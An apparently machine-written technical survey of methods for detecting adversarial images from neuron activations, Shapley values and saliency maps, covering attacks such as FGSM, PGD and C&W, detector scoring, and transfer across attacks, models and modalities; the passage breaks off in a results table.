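# Detecting adversarial images from Shapley values, neuron activations and saliency maps, and whether these signals carry over to other inputs

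## Adversarial images and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to find such changes with little computation. In the paper's demonstration, shifting each pixel value of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

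Some defences retrain the classifier to resist such changes. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate test to label each input clean or adversarial. The detectors discussed here test for traces of the attack in the values of the classifier's neurons, or in scores for how much each pixel or neuron contributed to the answer. These values and scores are called signals. Researchers developed most of them on small images, and how well they work on text, sound or tables of data is an open question.

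### What counts as a small change

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and c for its correct class. In the definition that Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, use, x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ c while ‖δ‖ < ε.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ measures its size, and ε is a small limit on that size, called the attacker's budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the wrong class that the attacker picked in advance.

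The size of a change to an image is usually measured in one of three ways. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The choice of norm can affect which of two changes counts as smaller. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 under all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L∞ size of 0.1.

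Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but they keep it because it is precise and because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

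Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs, where the weights have average size m. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. This increase grows with n, even though the L∞ size of the change stays at ε.

### The attacks, and how confident the wrong answer is

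Six attacks recur in experiments on detection:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error (L∞).
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack based on gradients alone, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back within the budget; the basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly identical but has no random starting point (L∞).
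- The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that lasts until the wrong class is ahead (versions exist for all three norms, and most detection work uses L2).
- DeepFool treats the classifier as if flat planes separated its classes, steps towards the nearest plane, and repeats until the label flips (L2).
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses gradients to find the most influential pixels and changes those, a few at a time (L0).
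- The Boundary Attack needs no gradients, only the predicted label, and works its way along the border between two classes to get closer to the original image (L2).

The penalty in the C&W attack also sets how firmly the classifier will hold the wrong answer. For a target class t it is

max( max over i ≠ t of Z(i) − Z(t), −κ ),

where Z(i) is the classifier's raw score for class i. With κ = 0 the search has nothing more to gain once the target class draws level with its nearest rival. The result is a low-confidence example, and, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, a further slight change may undo it. With a large κ the target class has to win by a wide margin, and the result is a high-confidence example. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, used 0 for low confidence and 50 for high.

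This matters because a low-confidence example lies very close to the border between classes. A detector trained only on such examples may learn to recognise closeness to the border, which an attacker can avoid by raising κ. Yang and colleagues found that three earlier detectors did much worse when the attack used a mix of confidence levels. High-confidence examples are also easy to produce. Even FGSM, a simple attack, fooled one of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers on 89.4% of images when allowed large perturbations, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong label.

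### Where the signals come from

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer uses learned weights to compute weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero). The last layer produces the raw class scores, or logits, and a function called softmax turns those into probabilities that add up to 1. A neuron's activation is its output for a given input. The last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, gets special attention because only a weighted sum separates it from the logits. It is often small, with 64 neurons in the classifier that Fidel and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

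Some detectors check whether an image's neuron activations look like those of clean images. Others use attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature or neuron contributed to the output. A saliency map shows the attribution for every pixel as an image. A leave-one-out score is the drop in the predicted class's probability when one feature is masked. A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, and SHAP is a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. Fidel and colleagues compute Shapley values for the neurons of the penultimate layer rather than for pixels.

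### Why an attacked image might look unusual inside

All of these detectors assume that the classifier's internal processing is unusual when it reaches a wrong answer on an adversarial image, even if the answer looks ordinary. Fidel and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to produce anomalous explanations. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region, where small changes to the input change the output a lot. Neither group derives its hypothesis from a theory of why adversarial examples exist, and there is no agreed theory. The best-known candidate explains them in terms of robust and non-robust features.

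*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones. A feature g is any function that turns an image x into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the expected value E[y·g(x)] is above zero. It is robust if this expected value stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image. A useful feature that is not robust in this sense is called non-robust. Ears might be a robust feature of cats, while a faint pattern that correlates with cats but that a tiny change can reverse would be non-robust.

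To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a different target class, then relabelled it with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A new classifier trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images when the target classes were random, and 43.7% when all images from the same original class had the same target class. Guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations carried information about the target classes.

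A clean photograph should rarely combine robust features of one class with non-robust features of another, so this mixture may be a sign of an attack. Activity in non-robust features alone is not a sign if classifiers also rely on those features for clean photographs. Fidel and colleagues build on this idea. They expect classifiers to rely more on non-robust features when the input is adversarial, which should change the pattern of importance across neurons, but they describe their reading of the patterns as speculation.

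The account also doesn't cover every attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), but they also found adversarial examples that make little use of non-robust features. They call these adversarial bugs, blind spots of one trained network. They tested for bugs by showing the original and the attacked image to four more copies of the network, trained from different random starts. If the copies barely react, the attack has not touched features that any network would learn from the data. With an L∞ budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 moved the copies by less than a tenth of the normal distance between the two classes. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2%. Bugs are also fragile. When the researchers designed attacks not to affect the copies, then applied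 random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, about 86% of the images went back to their original label. Ordinary PGD images kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. A signal that depends on instability could therefore work well on bugs and poorly on attacks that use non-robust features.

A newer explanation of adversarial images starts from the idea that networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) model the measured value of feature j as its own activation plus interference, which is the sum of all other active features, each weighted by its overlap with j. Natural images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate combinations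 that natural data never produces. In toy networks, where the best attack can be calculated from the geometry of the features, they found that PGD came very close to it (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) also studied toy networks and found that attacked inputs activated many interfering features together, while clean inputs activated few. A detector would need a difference like this to identify attacked inputs.

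The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker. Nobody can yet increase or decrease superposition in them, so Gorton and Lewis had to measure it indirectly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that a formula for such attacks does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

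A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice, because AUC also counts performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags a third of all clean images. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. One of the older activation-based detectors they tested had an AUC of 0.945 against C&W attacks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. It caught almost none of the adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate, 52% of them at a 5% rate, and 80% at a 10% rate.

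Even these rates don't account for how rare attacks are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images are adversarial, and that a detector catches 98% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, like the one Yang and colleagues ran, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real when only 10 in 10,000 images are adversarial, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the strictest setting they report.

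### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can't see inside the model can only query it, or build a substitute model and hope that attacks on the substitute also work on the original. An attacker who knows the model but not the detector can use the model's gradients to craft the image, and most published detection figures assume this attacker. An attacker who knows both can mount a detector-aware attack, which searches for an image that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score low.

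Papers define "white-box" differently, which can mislead readers. Fidel and colleagues use it for an attacker with full access to the classifier, while Yang and colleagues call this gray-box and reserve white-box for an attacker who also knows the detector. Outside detection, white-box testing is the norm because, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), full knowledge allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Carlini and colleagues hold detectors to the same standard. Secrecy about how a defence works seldom lasts, and they consider stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum".

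### What transfer can mean

In most writing on adversarial examples, transfer means that an image made to fool one model also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to models learning the same non-robust features from similar data. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal geometry became more similar.

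Cross-attack transfer means that a detector trained on some attacks also catches attacks absent from its training data. Researchers test it by leaving one attack out of training, or by training on a single attack and testing on the rest. Transfer across models means that a detector built for one classifier also works on another, which is much harder for any detector that relies on individual neurons. Fidel and colleagues' detector takes 640 Shapley values from their CIFAR-10 classifier (64 neurons times ten classes) and 1,280 from their digit classifier, so neither version could accept the other's input. Matching sizes wouldn't solve the problem, because the fifth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in another. A detector that reduces its signal to one number, such as the spread of the leave-one-out scores, can at least run on a new model, though its threshold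 may no longer fit.

Cross-modality transfer, from images to another kind of input such as text, can mean that the method transfers or that the trained detector does. The method transfers if someone can compute the same kind of signal on text, for example by masking words instead of pixels, then train a new detector on attacked text and get good results. The trained detector transfers if it works on text without retraining. Success with the method would show that attacks on both kinds of input disturb the same kind of quantity, but not that they disturb it in the same way, which an unchanged detector would need.

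## Detectors that read neuron activations

An attack can't change a classifier's answer without changing the activations that produce it. *RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) starts from this fact. A detector has only the attacked image and the class that the model predicts for it, so it can't compare the activations with those of the original image. It can work only if the activations also look unusual next to those of clean images that the model puts in the same class.

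The main experiments, from 2017 to 2020, all used convolutional networks. These networks slide small learned filters across an image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. Besides CIFAR-10, the usual test sets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

### Distance from clean images

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images, and that attacks push an image off it. They look for this in the last hidden layer. Write φ(x) for the vector of activations there, t for the predicted class, and X_t for the training images of that class. Their first score is a kernel density:

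K(x) = Σ over xᵢ in X_t of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its activations are close to those of x, and almost 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly this contribution falls with distance. A low sum means that x has few neighbours among the clean images of its predicted class.

Density may miss an attack that has moved the image very near the clean images of the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues add a second score, dropout uncertainty. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons. They leave it on at test time, run the image through the network T = 50 times, and measure how much the class probabilities vary:

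U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖yᵢ‖² − ‖ȳ‖²,

where yᵢ is the vector of class probabilities on run i and ȳ is the average over all the runs. Near a border between classes, losing a few neurons can flip the answer, so U should be high there.

Two versions of the BIM attack show why it helps to have both the uncertainty and density scores. BIM-A stops as soon as the label flips, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps and ends well past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of BIM-A images but only 4.0% of BIM-B images. Density was more useful for BIM-B, falling for 98.8% of those images.

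Feinman and colleagues combined the scores with logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The combination had an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, where FGSM was the hardest attack to detect (0.722). The non-adversarial test images included some with random noise, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging any disturbance. Feinman and colleagues trained the combined detector on images from every attack they tested, so Fidel and colleagues' description of the method as needing no adversarial examples holds only for the two separate scores.

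Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argue that density can miss what is unusual about an attacked image. They show a normal point and an adversarial point with the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but with neighbours arranged differently around them. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this arrangement. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In the same way, the faster the number of neighbours grows with distance, the more dimensions the data fill around that point. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

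LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

For example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7. Neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 8.5, because they are concentrated near the outer edge, as points in a high-dimensional ball are.

Ma and colleagues expect clean images to lie on low-dimensional surfaces. An attack can usually alter every pixel, so it can move an image off its surface in any direction, and the attacked image's neighbours are likely to come from more than one surface. Both effects should raise the image's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The researchers computed LID at every layer, using neighbours from a random batch of 100 clean images, and trained a logistic regression on the results for clean, noisy and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.989 against C&W and 0.824 against a one-step gradient attack, compared with 0.938 and 0.704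 for density and uncertainty together. LID differed most between clean and attacked images in the last layers.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compare an image with the average of each class instead of with individual neighbours. For each class c they compute the mean activation vector μ_c of the clean training images. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how far each neuron usually strays from its class mean and which neurons rise and fall together. With f(x) for the activation vector of x, the score is

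M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Without the minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean. A deviation counts as large if clean images rarely deviate in that direction.

Take a layer with only two neurons. Suppose that the mean for cats is (2, 2) and the mean for dogs is (6, 2), that both neurons have variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. For an image that deviates from a class mean by (a, b), the squared distance is then

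(a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

An image at (3, 3) deviates from the cat mean by (1, 1), which gives 0.4 / 0.36, or about 1.1. An image at (3, 1) deviates by (1, −1), which gives 3.6 / 0.36 = 10. Both images are the same straight-line distance from the cat mean. The dog mean is farther away in both cases (41.1 and 14.4), so the scores are −1.1 and −10. If clean cats followed a Gaussian distribution, 57% of them would be farther out than (3, 3), but fewer than 1% would be farther out than (3, 1). A detector would flag the image at (3, 1) because one neuron is above its cat mean while the other is below.

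Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this choice. If the classes are Gaussian and share one covariance matrix, the correct class probabilities take the same softmax form that an ordinary classifier uses in its last layer. They infer that a trained classifier's activations may be roughly Gaussian within each class. This doesn't strictly follow, because other distributions lead to the same form. But they tested the idea by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, and this was about as accurate as the original classifier.

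The full detector also changes each test image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. It also computes scores at several layers and combines them in a weighted sum. The detector estimates the means and covariance from clean images alone, but it needs adversarial images as well to learn the weights.

On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet, Mahalanobis distance detected C&W attacks with an AUC of 0.958. LID reached 0.822 in the same test, compared with the 0.989 that Ma and colleagues had reported on a smaller network, so a detector's results can evidently vary a lot with the classifier and the attack settings. Mahalanobis distance has remained in wider use than its rivals, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still describes it as a standard score for detecting adversarial examples.

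### Following an image through the layers

If an attack makes a classifier label a dog as a ship, the image still looks like a dog. In the early layers its activations should resemble those of other dogs, and by the last layer they must resemble those of ships. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, built a detector that looks for this switch:

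1. At each layer, compress the activations to at most 100 numbers.
2. Find the five clean images with the most similar activations at that layer, and give the image the label that most of them have. This yields a sequence of labels, one per layer.
3. Using clean images, estimate Pᵢ, the probability that the label changes between layer i − 1 and layer i.
4. Score a new image by adding log Pᵢ for every layer where its label changes and log(1 − Pᵢ) for every layer where it stays the same. Flag the image if the total is too low.

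Clean images often change label in the early layers, where the network has not yet separated the classes, but seldom near the end. If 40% of clean images change label at some early layer and 1% at some late one, a change at the early layer adds −0.9 to the score and a change at the late layer adds −4.6.

Katzir and Elovici's detector reached an AUC of 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. They estimated the probabilities from clean images only, but they chose the threshold using C&W images and tested no other attack. The classifier misclassified 6.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, but those images made up 30% to 40% of the false alarms, because they too changed label late. Without them the AUC rose to 0.95. The detector therefore seems to respond to confused processing in general, whether or not an attack caused it.

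Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, also work layer by layer. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. They trained one on the clean activations at each of several layers. If z is the activation vector at a layer, E the compressing half and D the rebuilding half, the reconstruction error is

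‖z − D(E(z))‖².

An autoencoder learns to rebuild patterns like those in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the activation vector z lies off the surface formed by clean activations. The researchers also recorded the length of the code vector, which shows whether z is in an unusual place along that surface. Reconstruction error was more useful than code length. FGSM images already stood out from clean ones in early layers, while DeepFool, C&W and PGD images stayed close to clean ones until the last layers.

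Wójcik and colleagues tested the detector both with and without attack examples in its training data, which gives a rare measure of how much those examples matter. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10 with a network of the DenseNet design:

| Attack | Trained on clean and attacked images | Trained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| PGD | 0.996 | 0.942 |
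| DeepFool | 0.914 | 0.653 |
| C&W | 0.978 | 0.682 |

The version with attack examples also used the full codes, while the other used only the error and the code length. This difference explains little of the gap, because cutting the first version's input to the same two numbers per layer lowered its average AUC by only 0.01. Most of the success against DeepFool and C&W therefore came from the examples of those attacks. With attack examples, the autoencoders also beat Mahalanobis distance in 26 of 30 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on ResNet, three of them against DeepFool.

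### Classifiers trained on activations

Some detectors use a second classifier, rather than geometry, to tell clean activations from attacked ones. Training this classifier requires adversarial examples. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to a middle layer of an image classifier. They froze the classifier, attacked every training image, and trained the small network to output the probability that an image was adversarial.

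On CIFAR-10, this detector was right more than 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, against every attack strong enough to push the classifier's accuracy below 30%. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, its accuracy was at least 85%, except against an iterative L2 attack limited to small changes, where it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on a version of the same attack that allowed larger changes then caught the small ones with 78% accuracy, so the small changes did leave a detectable trace that the first detector had not learned to recognize.

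RAID, by Eniser and colleagues, is simpler. It records every neuron's activation on clean and attacked images and discards the half of the neurons whose average activation changes least. It then picks 64 of the rest at random and trains a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on them. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.91 against both C&W and DeepFool. At the operating point reported for C&W, the detector caught 93% of attacked images but also flagged 24% of clean ones, which would make it unusable where attacks are rare.

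RAID's AUC of 1.00 against FGSM, BIM and PGD deserves little weight because these attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is almost ten times the 8/255 limit that Crawford and colleagues used in their larger test, and the changes would be easy to see.

Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, choose their neurons more deliberately. They find weights W that predict the class labels L of a set of images from the matrix X of their activations:

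minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖² subject to ‖w_j‖₁ ≤ μ for every class j.

The limit μ on the total size of each class's weights forces most of them to zero, leaving non-zero weights only for the neurons relevant to that class. The researchers select neurons this way once for clean images of a class and once for attacked images that the model puts in that class, and keep the neurons selected both times. A random forest then uses the activations of the neurons kept for the predicted class.

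With the strictest limit, the detector used less than 2% of the 3,272 channels in a CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 95.4% against FGSM, 92.6% against JSMA and 87.9% against C&W. Accuracy fell to 80.5% on C&W images made with stronger settings than those in its training data. Finding the relevant neurons from clean images alone worked about as well, though the forest still needed attacked images for training.

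In testing RAID, Eniser and colleagues found that the 64 neurons with the largest average change detected attacks hardly better than 64 random ones from the more responsive half. On CIFAR-10, the neurons that changed least carried no signal (an AUC of 0.5). An attack therefore seems to leave a similar trace in many neurons, so a small sample of them is enough. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (Sperl and Böttinger, 2020) describes another detector that reads neuron activations, which Sperl and others had also applied to data other than images.

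### Attacks missing from the training data

If activations reveal attacks in general, a detector trained on one attack should catch the others. Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet. They trained three detectors on the attack they would face, then trained them again on FGSM alone. The density detector in this comparison uses the classifier's own confidence in place of dropout uncertainty. The AUCs were:

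| Detector | Training attack | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | Same as in the test | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| Density and confidence | FGSM only | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| LID | Same as in the test | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| LID | FGSM only | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Same as in the test | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FGSM only | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

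Mahalanobis distance transferred well to BIM and C&W but poorly to DeepFool. The density detector scored 0.162 on BIM, far below chance, so it ranked most attacked images as cleaner than the clean ones. Ma and colleagues trained a dropout-uncertainty detector on a one-step attack, and its AUC on BIM-B was even lower, at 0.027. They suggest that BIM-B pushes images so far past the decision boundary that switching off half the neurons in a layer hardly changes the model's answer. The answer would then vary less on attacked images than on clean ones, so a detector that treats high uncertainty as suspicious would rank the clean images as more suspicious.

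Transfer also depends on which attacks the detector was trained on. On CIFAR-10, when Eniser and colleagues trained RAID on L∞ attacks, its AUC was 0.54 on L2 attacks and 0.52 on the L0 attack, little better than chance. Training on L2 attacks instead gave 0.95 on L∞ attacks and 0.91 on the L0 attack. Metzen and colleagues similarly found that detectors trained on small changes to images also caught larger changes of the same kind, but detectors trained on large changes often failed on smaller ones.

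One possible explanation is that weak attacks leave both an obvious trace and a subtle one. A detector trained on them can rely on the obvious trace alone, and then fail when a stronger attack leaves only the subtle one. But training on strong attacks doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet test, a detector trained on the L∞ version of DeepFool was right 81% to 91% of the time across all five attacks, but their CIFAR-10 detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly. They suggest that transfer depends on whether different attacks are consistent in which of the many possible changes they make to an image.

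A detector can also fail on the same attack when the attack's settings change. Ma and colleagues left the effect of attack confidence on LID to future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varying the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. In a second experiment, they made the adversarial images on a different network, and LID was ineffective. That is a serious gap, because attackers who rely on a substitute model work this way. Lu, Chen and Yu concluded from the two experiments that LID has only limited ability to characterise adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues' results with mixed confidence levels also suggest that such detectors are fragile.

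RAID held up better. Eniser and colleagues included C&W images that the classifier assigned to the wrong class with at least 95% probability, and on CIFAR-10 the AUC was at least 0.85 in all of their comparison tests. But they had trained the detector on all six of their standard attacks, so this result is little evidence of how well it detects new kinds of attack.

When Granda and colleagues compared activations on CIFAR-10, attacked images lay closer to the average of the attack's target class than clean images from other classes did. A detector based on distance has to rely on the remaining gap between attacked images and the target class. Raising the attack's confidence may narrow that gap, so high-confidence misclassifications could be hard to detect.

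Images that nobody has attacked can also produce unusual activations. Lee and colleagues designed their score to flag unfamiliar images as well as attacked ones. With settings learned only from clean CIFAR-10 images and FGSM attacks on them, it separated unattacked images of house numbers from SVHN from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 0.955. A high score is therefore evidence that an image is unlike the training data, whether or not it was attacked. A system that receives many unfamiliar images could raise false alarms much more often than tests on CIFAR-10 alone would suggest.

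Detectors based on activations still appear in the literature, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one that learns how hidden neurons normally respond to natural images. But the detection rates above are older results from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. These models also have hidden layers, so one can compute a class mean or a reconstruction error for them. However, the best layer to use varied with the attack even among convolutional networks, so the thresholds and detection rates can't be assumed to hold for vision transformers.

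## Detectors that read saliency maps

A person can lay a saliency map over the photograph and look at it, which isn't possible with a list of neuron activations. If an attack makes a classifier label a dog as a ship, the pixels that support "ship" are unlikely to be the ones that supported "dog". Saliency-based detectors try to recognise the maps that wrong answers produce.

### Two kinds of map, and what an attack does to them

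The simplest map is the gradient of the class score. If S_c(x) is the classifier's score for the class c that it predicts, the value for pixel i is

G_i(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x_i.

A large value in a saliency map means that a slight change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Some versions ignore the sign. One backward pass through the network gives the values for every pixel.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of x, which can be misleading. Suppose that a score rises in step with a pixel's value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is 0, although the pixel has raised the score by 1. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image u (an all-black one, for example) to x:

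IG_i(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(u + α(x − u)) / ∂x_i dα.

The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions for all the pixels always add up to S_c(x) − S_c(u), a property that researchers call completeness.

An attack changes the gradient map in two ways. It slightly shifts the point at which the detector computes the gradient, and it changes the predicted class, so the detector computes the gradient of a different score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* that on handwritten digits the map for the wrong class looks rather like the attacker's perturbation, but that on larger photographs it does not.

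With integrated gradients, the map adds up to the new class's score instead of the old one's because of completeness. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) also found that positive attributions were spread over more pixels in attacked ImageNet photographs than in clean ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, Yap, Xu and Prabhu base a detector on the entropy of the gradient map, which is high when the saliency is spread evenly and low when a few pixels hold most of it. Another detector measures the spread of leave-one-out scores.

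### Training on attacked images and their maps

Zhang and colleagues gave a second classifier the image and its gradient map, stacked as extra colour channels. To train it, they attacked every training image, computed maps for the clean and attacked versions, and taught the classifier to tell the two versions apart. An attacker then has to keep the image and its map consistent.

On MNIST, the detector caught at least 99% of attacked images and wrongly flagged at most about 1% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 98% of FGSM images with a false positive rate of 2%, and 95% of C&W images with a rate of 6%. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, where C&W was the hardest attack to detect, it caught 84% to 94% of attacked images depending on the attack, with a false positive rate of 7% to 11%.

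These numbers are good, but they don't show that the saliency map was responsible. Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on first-layer feature maps without saliency, and it caught 99.0% of attacked images. They added saliency because an attacker who knew about the simpler detector could defeat it almost every time.

The detector's accuracy also depended on the strength of the attacks in its training data. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the smallest of four perturbation budgets was 91% accurate on the largest, but one trained on the largest was only 58% accurate on the smallest. Detectors trained on iterative attacks also did better on FGSM than detectors trained on FGSM did on iterative attacks. Metzen and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in detectors trained on activations, so adding a saliency map evidently doesn't remove it.

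Saliency maps can be learnt instead of computed from gradients. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a separate masking model to learn which parts of an image to hide to change the classifier's scores. The trained model produces a map for a new image in a single forward pass, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the maps were sharp and easy to interpret. Researchers have also trained adversarial-image detectors on learnt masks. These masks depend on the masking model as well as the classifier, so an odd mask could mean that the attack disrupted the masking model.

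### Altering the image with its own map

*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to detect attacked images without a second classifier. The method lays an image's saliency map over the image, runs the result through the original classifier, and flags the image if the predicted label changes. The idea is that the map of a clean photograph should highlight the object in it, so emphasising that region should not change the label. The map of an attacked photograph may highlight some other region, and emphasising that could change the label.

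Their maps come from Grad-CAM, a method that works on the channels of a convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Write f^k for the k-th channel, N for the number of positions in it, and y_c for the score of class c. Each channel gets a weight

a_k = (1/N) Σ ∂y_c / ∂f^k_ij, summed over all positions (i, j),

and the map is ReLU(Σ a_k f^k), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that support the class. A parameter θ sets how strongly to overlay it.

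Ye and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with the VGG16 and ResNet-50 networks. They left out their CIFAR-10 results because the maps of such small images were poor. They also tried combining the overlay with other alterations, including subtracting the image's average brightness. The table gives the percentage of images whose label changed. For clean images, these changes are false alarms.

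| Alteration | Network | Clean | FGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, θ = 0.1 | VGG16 | 5.2 | 18.4 | 30.4 |
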